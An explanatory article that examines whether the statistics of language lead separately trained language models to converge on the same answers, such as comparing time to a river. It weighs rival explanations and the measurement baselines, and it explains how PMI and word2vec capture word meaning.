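# Does language itself make independently trained language models behave alike?

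## What exactly is the claim, and what are its rivals?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Competing companies build these programs separately, yet the programs often give much the same answers to questions that have no right answer. In the best-known example, from *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times to each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Candles, trains, glaciers and pickpockets appeared far less often.

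One hypothesis is that language itself causes this agreement, because any program that learns to predict text picks up the same associations between words and so gives the same answer. But the models may also agree because they learned from the same documents, because their makers built them in the same way, or because some of them learned from text that other models had written. Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of why a model gives one answer more often than others.

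### From training text to a favourite answer

A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are initially random. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Given a question, it may simply produce a list of further questions.

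Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the usual order: fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, then training on ranked answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs.

The finished model gives a probability for each possible next word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts them. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which made the river case known, sampled at temperature 1 and excluded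 the least likely words, those in roughly the last tenth of the probability. So a low temperature did not produce the river majority, though the cutoff must have removed some of the odder comparisons.

To judge whether two answers are alike, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on exact wording. Most use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or whole texts. Embeddings lie close together when their meanings are similar. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of "cat", which lies near "kitten" and far from "truck". Each embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows, equal to 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

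### The language explanation

The hypothesis is that the semantic statistics of language, also called its semantic structure, are enough to make separately trained models favour the same outputs. These statistics are the patterns of which words and ideas occur together in text or can replace one another. In English, for example, both time and water pass, flow and run out. These shared verbs put "time" and "river" in similar contexts, even if nobody ever writes "time is a river". A network that learns to predict enough English learns this overlap, and gives "river" a high probability when prompted to compare time to something. If so, the choice of training documents would matter little, because any large sample of English contains the same overlap.

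Some evidence suggests that this kind of diffuse structure exists. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and that this regularity leads models to arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, so the information is evidently spread throughout the text, not only in the sentences that state it outright. However, this result concerns how words are arranged inside a model, which is some way from showing that language leads models to share behaviour such as favouring the same metaphor.

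The strong claim is that language is enough to make two models favour the river even when they share no documents, were trained by different methods and had no exposure to each other's output. Nobody seems to have set up that situation yet. The weaker claim, that language contributes something to the agreement, is hard to deny, since models that had learned no common language could hardly produce the same sentence.

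A theoretical argument seems to support the claim, but only for models trained on text from the same distribution. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that if language models perfectly fitted the distribution that generated their training text, they would all become the same model. Court judgments and romance novels are both English, but their distributions are different, so a model that perfectly learned one would differ a good deal from a model that perfectly learned the other.

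Real training also falls short of the ideal. Fehlauer and colleagues compared runs of small models (14 to 410 million weights) that used the same text and design but had different random starting points. By the end, the runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare words they agreed less at the end than at the start. They also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words, which matters here because a metaphor's vehicle, the thing it compares its subject to, is normally a noun. Larger models returned to agreement faster, so the gap may be much smaller in commercial systems.

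### The rivals

Two models are "independently trained" if they came from separate random starting weights and separate runs, even if they learned from the same text. The simplest rival explanation, shared text, is therefore that the models agree because they trained on many of the same documents. If every developer collects the same poems, sermons and quotation pages that call time a river, that would be enough to explain why their models call it one too.

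The shared recipe explanation is that models behave alike because they have similar architectures, objectives and post-training methods. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that researchers have preferences in common and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the insides of language models on a similarity score where 1 means the same internal geometry. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. A good deal of internal likeness therefore exists before a network has processed any text. But an untrained network produces gibberish, so architecture alone cannot produce the shared answers. The recipe would have to lead models to the same few answers out of the many that the text makes available. Post-training could plausibly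 do this, since developers reward particular kinds of answer at that stage.

The remaining rival explanation is copying between models, since some models are trained on text that other models wrote. A developer may do this on purpose, by having an existing model write training examples, or by accident, by collecting web pages that contain chatbot output. Jiang and colleagues list contamination by such synthetic data and shared data pipelines as possible causes of the agreement they measured, but test neither. Copying can explain why one model came to answer like another, but not why the copied model favoured the river in the first place. That requires one of the other explanations.

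Language may also only pass on the structure of the world it describes. Ramidi and Scharp take up Søgaard's argument that words people use together tend to name things that occur together. For example, "mountain", "trail" and "camping" are close together in a model because mountains, trails and camping occur together on hiking trips. Huh and colleagues go further, treating texts and images as two projections of one reality and arguing that all capable models move toward the statistics of that reality. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a growing body of research finds similar internal representations in models trained on different datasets or even different types of data, which would fit this view.

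The world account has trouble explaining the river. Time and rivers don't occur together in the world the way trails and mountains do on a hike, although both do seem to move in only one direction. Ramidi and Scharp make a related objection with the word "dragon", which has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese although dragons don't exist. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version that avoids the problem, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. For a model trained only on text, that structure would include writers' habits as well as the things they write about.

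The world account and the language explanation both predict that two English models trained on separate documents will agree. Their predictions differ in other cases, such as a model trained on a language whose speakers live in the same world but have different idioms for it.

### What "language itself" could mean

"Language itself" can mean at least three things. It can mean features common to all human languages (the universal reading), features of one particular language, usually English (the English reading), or features of the writing that happens to be on the internet, with its fashions and gaps (the online-record reading). A result can support any one of these readings without being evidence for or against the others.

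In the widest multilingual test so far, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave prompts in 13 languages to 23 models and compared the answers with those of human volunteers. In 12 of the languages, different models' answers resembled one another more than different people's did. In Basque, the people's answers were more alike. This is evidence against the view that only English produces agreement. It does not establish the universal reading, because the study always compared answers to the same prompt in the same language. The Japanese answers could cluster around one idea and the Russian answers around another, in which case each language would be having its own effect. The models are also multilingual, so a preference learned from English could carry over into Japanese. And since their makers may have used overlapping documents and similar methods,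 shared text and a shared recipe remain as plausible as before.

Work on word meanings gives the universal reading partial support. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, trained models on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and found that meanings varied less within a semantic domain than between domains. Concrete meanings also varied less across languages than abstract ones. Time is highly abstract, so one might expect languages to differ more on it than on a concrete topic such as dogs. Even where languages match, the cause may be the world rather than language. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports similarities across languages, attributes them to the reality all speakers share, and does not claim support for universal properties of language.

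The most telling case for the online-record reading is *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which put questions about 300 writing systems to four model families from competing companies and collected 12,000 answers. All four departed from the expected rates in nearly the same directions. It is hard to see how English grammar or vocabulary could cause that, but lopsided coverage on the web easily could, and the paper points to the "same globally aggregated web" as the one thing the four have in common. However, shared text would produce the same pattern, so this case cannot show which of the two explanations is right.

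The online-record reading and the shared-text reading make different predictions in principle. If someone divided the web so that no page fell in both halves and trained models on each half, the online-record reading predicts that the models would still agree, because the same habits appear in both halves, while the shared-text reading predicts that they would agree less. The two readings are harder to separate for a stock phrase that appears on thousands of pages, because the phrase is both a habit of the record and, more or less, a document that both halves contain.

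### Modes and attractors

A model's mode is the answer, or cluster of answers, it is most likely to give in a single draw. A model can have a strong mode that other models don't share, so Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within a model from similarity across models.

Two models can each repeat themselves heavily and still mostly disagree with each other. If model A gives answer i with probability p_i and model B gives it with probability q_i, two answers from A match with probability Σp_i², and an answer from A matches one from B with probability Σp_i·q_i. Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models with an opening line in the style of an assistant. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 called it a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. At those rates, two Llama answers match at least 75% of the time, but a Llama answer matches an OLMo answer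 at most 24% of the time. The language explanation is about agreement across models, so evidence that one model repeats itself does not support it.

An attractor is a state, or set of states, toward which a repeated process moves from many starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The 750 river answers don't come from a repeated process, because each started from the same request rather than from the previous answer. They show a mode but leave open whether there is an attractor.

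Researchers have to run a loop to find an attractor. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes one in which models train on model-written text for ten generations. The distance between runs with different random seeds fell from 0.042 to 0.019, where 0 means identical distributions, so the runs moved toward a common endpoint. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. Conversations from different models started in much the same region of an embedding space and then separated, with each model settling in its own region. So models can have attractors without sharing one. As *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out, the experimenter also decides whether new text replaces the old, follows it or is mixed with outside material, so the process never depends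 on the model alone.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be partly right. To see how they differ, we can take two models that agree, change one condition while holding the rest fixed, and suppose that a single explanation is the whole story. The world account also has a row, although under it none of these four changes would disturb the agreement. Only a change in the world that the texts describe would do so.

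| Explanation | No documents in common | Different human languages | Different training recipes | No chatbot text in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language explanation | Agreement stays | Stays on the universal reading; falls on the English reading; on the online-record reading, depends on how alike the two languages' web pages are | Stays | Stays |
| Shared text | Falls | Falls, unless the documents are translations of each other | Stays | Stays, if the human-written documents are still the same |
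| Shared recipe | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Copying between models | Stays, if both sets of documents include chatbot text | Falls, unless chatbot text crosses over in translation | Stays | Falls |
| Structure of the world | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

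## Do different models really give the same answers?

The predictions in that table matter only if separately built models agree more closely than any set of sensible answers to the same question would. The river majority is striking, but it comes from a single prompt.

### The Artificial Hivemind experiment

To test models on things people really ask chatbots, Jiang and colleagues selected 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to pick out the requests that allow many good answers. The resulting set, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke about electric vehicles or a tip for managing a team.

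The comparison between models used 100 of these prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and a majority called 89 of the 100 open-ended. The judges differed on how open the prompts were, with 35% of the judgments putting the number of reasonable answers above 20 and 19% putting it below three. Some agreement between models is unsurprising, because a few prompts leave little room to disagree.

More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of them. Jiang and colleagues compared answers by embedding them with an OpenAI embedding model and taking the cosine similarity. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its answers were about as close to an American model's as to another Chinese model's.

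Sometimes the models also shared wording. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". In the most extreme example, two models gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." But both were Qwen models from Alibaba, so that match is poor evidence that independently developed models agree.

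The similarity doesn't depend much on the exact wording of the prompt. Jiang and colleagues took 30 prompts, had a model paraphrase each one four times, and collected answers from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

Jiang and colleagues also leave open whether the models memorised such answers or generalised to them from their training text. The language explanation would fall under generalisation.

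### One river and a long tail

Jiang and colleagues described the answers about time as forming two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They saw the clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, which shows only the two directions in which the answers vary most. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained answers from 43 of the original models and found that two such directions accounted for only 18% to 19% of the variation, so the plot left out most of the differences.

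They then tried a method that uses no embeddings. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, read each answer and recorded its vehicle. In the original paper's data, 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90.2% used a river. A thief was next at 4.5%, weaving appeared in 3.3%, and many other vehicles appeared rarely.

The newer set of 750 answers shows the same pattern. Sculptors appear in 18.4% of them and weavers in 13.6%, but those figures make the alternatives to the river look more common than they are, because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and no other metaphor exceeded 6%.

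The language model that labelled the answers can make mistakes. To check its labels, a separate copy of the model read 100 random answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed with them about whether a river was present in all 100 of the newer answers and 98 of the older ones. Two copies of the same model might make the same mistakes, but a river is easy to recognize.

The correction makes the agreement about time look stronger. If the answers had split evenly between rivers and weavers, two chosen at random would match only half the time.

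### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 (the maximum is 1) shows that two answers agree depends on the null baseline, which is the score to expect from answers that don't share an idea.

Jiang and colleagues took their baseline from random pairs of answers to different prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air, which have no topic, vocabulary or format in common. Two strangers' answers about the oxygen would easily score higher, even if one predicted giant insects and the other fires.

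Schaeffer and colleagues therefore asked how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped answers with similar embeddings. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 assign an idea to each answer from the text alone. The two methods gave similar results, as the middle rows show.

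| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different models, any ideas | 0.71 to 0.82 | not reported | not reported |
| Same prompt, same model, any ideas | above 0.8 in most cases | 81% | 61.2% |

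An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline, the score for answers that don't share an idea, matters. Suppose that, for some prompt, answers that share an idea score 0.9 and answers that don't score 0.7. If two models average 0.76, then 30% of their answer pairs share an idea, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. Assuming a baseline of 0.11 instead would raise the estimate to 82%, because (0.76 − 0.11) / (0.9 − 0.11) ≈ 0.82.

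The baseline also varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues grouped answers by embedding, the similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, so a single threshold of 0.8 is too strict for some prompts and meaningless for others. Even within one prompt, cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

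The similarity score can also understate agreement. In the newer answers about time, the average dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine) was 0.301 over all pairs and 0.144 over pairs from the same model. With 15 models, one pair in 15 comes from a single model, so pairs from different models must average about 0.31, a similarity of 0.69. That is slightly below what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas on other prompts, even though four in five of these answers mention a river. Differences in length and format, including the menus, probably lower the score.

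Some excess remains under the stricter baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compare their 20% and 32% with the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported, and conclude that real pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. However, the 61.2% is for answers from the same model, sampled with min-p, a method meant to increase variety. The two- to threefold excess is therefore evidence that models repeat themselves, but it doesn't measure how much different models agree.

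The average similarity between different models' answers ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. The nearest comparison is the stricter baseline of 0.70 to 0.72, for answers that express different ideas. The top of the first range is clearly above that baseline, but the bottom is hardly distinguishable from it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different selections of models and prompts. The baseline may also be too strict, since all its answers come from models. If assistants share habits of phrasing, those habits also make their answers with different ideas more similar, and a baseline of human answers might be lower.

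Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that needs no threshold. For each prompt, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. If every model kept to its own kind of answer, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate what the count would be if the model's identity made no difference. A random draw of 50 answers would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so it would include 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models on average. Eight is well above one, so the models do overlap, but nobody knows what count 25 independent human writers would produce.

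### Would people do the same?

People compare time to a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the comparison to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus and point out that a model that favours it might be reproducing human habits. They started to collect answers from people but stopped after a three-prompt pilot because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

In *We're different, we're the same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to both people and models and found that the models' answers were more alike than the people's. One task in tests of this kind is to list unusual uses for an everyday object. Because everyone answers the same question, the shared topic makes answers more similar in both groups, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the random-pair baseline. Davey and colleagues compared models with volunteers and found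 a similar result in most of the languages they tested.

Individual outputs may score well on creativity even when the collection is uniform, a point for which Jiang and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's work. Someone who asks one chatbot one question can't notice this uniformity.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the models agree only because they were given the same prompt. It is less clear how far the comparisons apply to longer writing. Naming an unusual use for a brick takes a few words, but many Infinity-Chat prompts require paragraphs, where models have more room to differ.

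### Similar content, different presentation

A single similarity score can't show which features two texts share. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

The researchers first checked what people mean by "similar" by having eight raters score 90 pairs of answers from 1 to 5, with three raters per pair. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, yet the raters gave it 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Across all pairs, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A measure that matches the texts sentence by sentence did better, at 0.606. Embedding similarity had no significant relation to the ratings for form.

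Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 Infinity-Chat prompts. They removed instructions such as "write in bullet points", which would have forced the models into the same format. For each measure they calculated a normalised score:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, D_intra is the distance between answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is as far away as a random answer. For embeddings, D_inter was 0.176, D_intra was 0.101 and D_random was 0.895, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

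| Feature of the answers | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Emotional tone | 0.797 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.101 |

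Models give answers with similar content and tone, but they word, begin and end them differently. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the rows is more trustworthy than the size of the numbers. D_random comes mostly from answers to different prompts, so the formula brings back the undemanding baseline. If we replaced it with the distance that Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas on one prompt, about 0.28, N for overall meaning would fall from 0.905 to roughly 0.6. The two teams used different embedding models, so the 0.6 isn't a real estimate, but it shows how much the 0.905 depends on the baseline.

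Different models give similar answers, but answers from the same model are much more alike. In raw distance, answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model (0.176 against 0.101).

These differences in presentation explain how models can agree and still be told apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to tell which model wrote a text. This would be impossible if models gave identical answers, but a classifier can use any consistent difference, however trivial. Even if two models compared time to a river in every answer, a classifier could separate them perfectly if a heading appeared at the start of all of one model's answers and none of the other's.

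The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected contain such a clue. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro offered a menu of metaphors in 86% of its answers about time, while none of the five OpenAI models ever did. Anyone who saw a menu could rule out OpenAI without reading the metaphors. So models that strongly agree about ideas can still be told apart, which means they have not become interchangeable.

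Models differ much more in their greetings than in their content, even though a greeting is also a likely sequence of words. This narrows what the language hypothesis has to explain. A supporter could reasonably reply that the hypothesis concerns the semantic structure of language, which has little to do with greetings, and that developers can set greetings in post-training. But a supporter who makes this argument accepts that language doesn't determine everything about an answer.

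### Are models becoming more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that the embedding distances between models shrank from 2023 to 2026. If agreement is growing, whatever causes it may be getting stronger too.

Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with embeddings, but not with most of their other measures. They tested five families of openly available models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% over the period, but the distance in meaning measured sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. Differences in vocabulary variety grew by 78%, those in openings by 85% and those in closings by 169%. But differences in one aspect of layout, the use of lists, fell by about 40%. Models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

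The two results about meaning can both be right. If two models give advice on running a team and both discuss communication, the embeddings of their answers will be close. But if one recommends weekly meetings and the other recommends anonymous feedback, few of their sentences will match. Newer models may be converging on the same general themes while differing in the details.

Over the same years, answers from the same model became more similar. The distance between them fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. This growing repetition within each model is easy to mistake for growing agreement between models, especially if you look only at pooled answers.

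The evidence for any trend is still limited. Five models a year give only ten pairs to compare, and the models also changed in size and architecture between releases. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling the prompts. This shows that the results hold for other prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether they hold for other model families. They also left out the largest commercial systems because sampling them so many times would have cost too much.

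A 2026 University of Copenhagen study of 27 models found that newer models gave somewhat more varied information. This doesn't necessarily contradict Patel and colleagues, because the study measured the variety of information that a model provides, whereas they measured the distance between models. Two models could each double the number of facts they mention and still mention the same facts as each other, which would increase variety but not the distance between them.

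The Copenhagen result is harder to reconcile with the finding that models increasingly repeat themselves, but the two may not conflict, since a model can reuse the same phrasing and layout while including a wider range of facts. Applying both measures to the same set of answers would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done this.

### How large is the agreement?

For answers about time, we can estimate the agreement between models without using embeddings. In the newer set, 80.5% of answers use a river, so two answers from different models will both use one about 64% of the time. In the older set, 90.2% use a river, which raises the estimate to about 81%. A few repetitive models can't be responsible for these shares. Each model gave 50 answers, so the 604 river answers in the newer set must have come from at least 13 of the 15 models, and those in the older set from at least 39 of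 the 43.

Models agree more about time than about most topics, though. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked for metaphors about 11 other topics and had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in a sample of 100 answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for 72% of answers about change, 68% about time and 63% about the Internet. (The figure for time differs from the river's 80.5% because it comes from a separate labelling, with only one idea per answer.) Answers on the other nine topics varied much more. The most common idea's share was 42% for travel and 41% for love, and only about 23% or 24% for silence, food, hope, beauty and nature.

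At those lower levels, it is no longer clear that the models agree at all. The leading idea about nature could come from just four of the 15 models, if those four always used it and the others never did, or all 15 could use it about a quarter of the time. The pooled percentages fit both possibilities, but only the second would be the kind of agreement across models that the language explanation requires.

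The agreement also depends on how people ask. Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking for something surprising, for example by telling the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The leading idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over the 12 topics. The share of answers that fitted no category roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The models still shared a preference, but a weaker one than the word "hivemind" suggests.

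Measurements show that models from competing companies agree heavily on a few open-ended requests and to an uncertain degree on many others. They agree mainly in content, and on creativity tests they agree with each other more than people do. No one has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the metaphor prompts, so we don't know how much more the models agree than people on those.

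## How could the statistics of language lead separate models to learn the same things?

In pretraining, developers give a model text and a rule for scoring its predictions, but no instruction to compare time to a river. If language leads separate models to the same answer at this stage, it has to do so by affecting how their predictions score.

### What the score rewards

The usual score is cross-entropy. At each point in the text, the model's loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability it gave to the word x that actually came next, and cross-entropy is the average of these losses. A lower score is better. If the text comes from a source with probabilities p, the average splits into two parts:

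H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the source. It measures how unpredictable the text remains even to someone who knows p exactly. The second part, D(p‖q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the score only by bringing q closer to p.

Suppose 40% of the metaphors for time in some body of text use a river. A model that also assigns a river 40% probability has a loss of 0.97 bits per metaphor when predicting whether a river appears, all of which is entropy. A model that assigns it 80% has a loss of 1.52 bits, of which 0.55 is divergence. So pretraining penalises a model for exaggerating how common a popular answer is.

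Only one distribution reaches the minimum, which is why Fehlauer and colleagues could say that perfect learners would all become the same model, regardless of their architectures and random starting points. But this requires the learners' texts to come from the same source, with enough text to reveal its probabilities. The networks must also be large enough to represent those probabilities, and training must find them.

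Training that stops short of the minimum doesn't guarantee this, even if the score keeps improving. When Fehlauer and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds, the runs quickly became more alike between training steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and about 2,000, they began to use context and became less alike. Cross-entropy fell throughout, so each run was still getting closer to the source, but in a different way. Runs of the smallest models never became more alike again.

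### Two samples with no document in common

The argument doesn't require the learners to read the same documents. Suppose that 3% of the time metaphors in a source use a candle, and two developers each collect 10,000 metaphors from it, with no document in common. The standard error of the share in each sample is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.17 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples would put the candle between 2.7% and 3.3%. If each model reproduces its own sample, the typical gap between the two is only about 0.24 points (0.17 × √2).

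The simplest version of the language explanation works well for common comparisons but badly for rare ones. A comparison that makes up one in 10,000 metaphors has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000, so if two developers collected separate samples of that size, almost half the time only one would include it.

The calculation also treats every metaphor as an independent choice, but writers quote one another. If the sample contained 100 copies of each metaphor, its 10,000 examples would represent only 100 independent choices, and the standard error would rise to 1.7 points.

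A bigger problem is that two developers may not be sampling from the same source. Here are two invented ones, which might be a poetry archive and a collection of business writing:

| Vehicle | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| River | 45% | 15% |
| Thief | 25% | 25% |
| Money | 10% | 40% |
| Anything else | 20% | 20% |

A model that learned source A perfectly would rank the river first, and one that learned source B perfectly would rank money first. Both would give the thief 25%, because that probability is the same in both sources, but nothing would lead them to the same top choice. More data would only make each model match its own source more exactly.

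The language explanation works only if different large collections of English have similar statistics in the patterns that affect what models learn. Researchers could check part of this without training any models, by counting metaphors in separate collections.

### How meaning gets into the numbers

The metaphors discussed so far appear in the text, where a model can count them. If writers rarely compare "time" to a "river" directly, a model can link the two words only through the contexts they share.

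The idea that contexts carry meaning is much older than language models. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, asked whether language has a structure that linguists can describe through the distribution of its elements, meaning where they occur. Researchers now credit him with the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Language Log's *Back to Bacon* traces the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" to a 1957 paper by the British linguist J.R. Firth.

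Textbooks usually cite Zellig Harris and J.R. Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette argue in *What company do words keep* that the two linguists' theories differ a good deal. Harris's theory concerns only the internal workings of linguistic forms, while Firth's takes in a broader context. In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, Firth refers to a "context of situation", which would include more than the neighbouring words. A model trained only on text has access to that situation only as far as somebody wrote it down. If Firth was right, the regularities that models learn may depend as much on what people do and choose to record as on English itself.

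To turn the hypothesis into numbers, researchers count how often words occur near each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so a standard correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Here P(w, c) is the probability that a word w and a context word c occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. Computed from counts, the fraction is (pairs containing both × all pairs) / (pairs containing w × pairs containing c).

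The table below uses invented counts from a text with a million word–context pairs. Each word's total is in brackets. Each cell gives the count and then the PMI in base 2, so a PMI of 3 means the pair occurs eight times as often as it would by chance.

| Word | "flow" (1,000) | "swift" (1,000) | "heavy" (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "time" (10,000) | 40; PMI 2 | 80; PMI 3 | 10; PMI −1 |
| "river" (1,000) | 16; PMI 4 | 8; PMI 3 | 1; PMI −1 |
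| "brick" (1,000) | 1; PMI 0 | 1; PMI 0 | 16; PMI 3 |

"Flow" occurs more often with "time" than with "river", but only because "time" is ten times as common. PMI corrects for this. If we treat each row of PMI values as an embedding, the cosine similarity is 0.94 between "time" and "river" and −0.27 between "time" and "brick". "Time" and "river" are similar because they share contexts, even though the table contains no counts of one next to the other.

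### Why word2vec learns this table

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns a list of numbers for each word and each context without explicitly building such a table. For every real word-context pair in the text, the program draws k random pairs. It then adjusts the numbers so that the dot product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

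Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the best dot products would be. Suppose that a pair occurs a times in the text and b times among the random pairs. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is a/(a + b). Word2vec converts a dot product x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and setting the two equal gives x = log(a/b). The random count b is k times what chance predicts for the pair, so

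x = PMI(w, c) − log k

The pair "river" and "flow" in the table occurs 16 times in the text, while chance predicts one. With k = 1, the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 16/17, or 94%. Word2vec is therefore implicitly factorising the PMI table. It fits two smaller tables, one for words and one for contexts, whose product is the PMI table shifted by log k.

The result is exact only if the lists are long enough to reproduce every cell. Levy and Goldberg used English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 terms, so the table had about 36 billion cells. With k = 1, word2vec missed the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% when each list had 100 numbers and by 7.4% when it had 1,000. In practice word2vec has to compress the table, and two runs could in principle compress it differently.

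Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out mathematically what a close approximation of word2vec learns during training. Starting from very small random values, the model learns the patterns in a PMI-like table one at a time, strongest first, until it has used all its embedding dimensions. On Wikipedia, each of the top patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. The final embeddings depend only on the statistics of the text and the training settings, except for a rotation, which doesn't change how similar any two words are.

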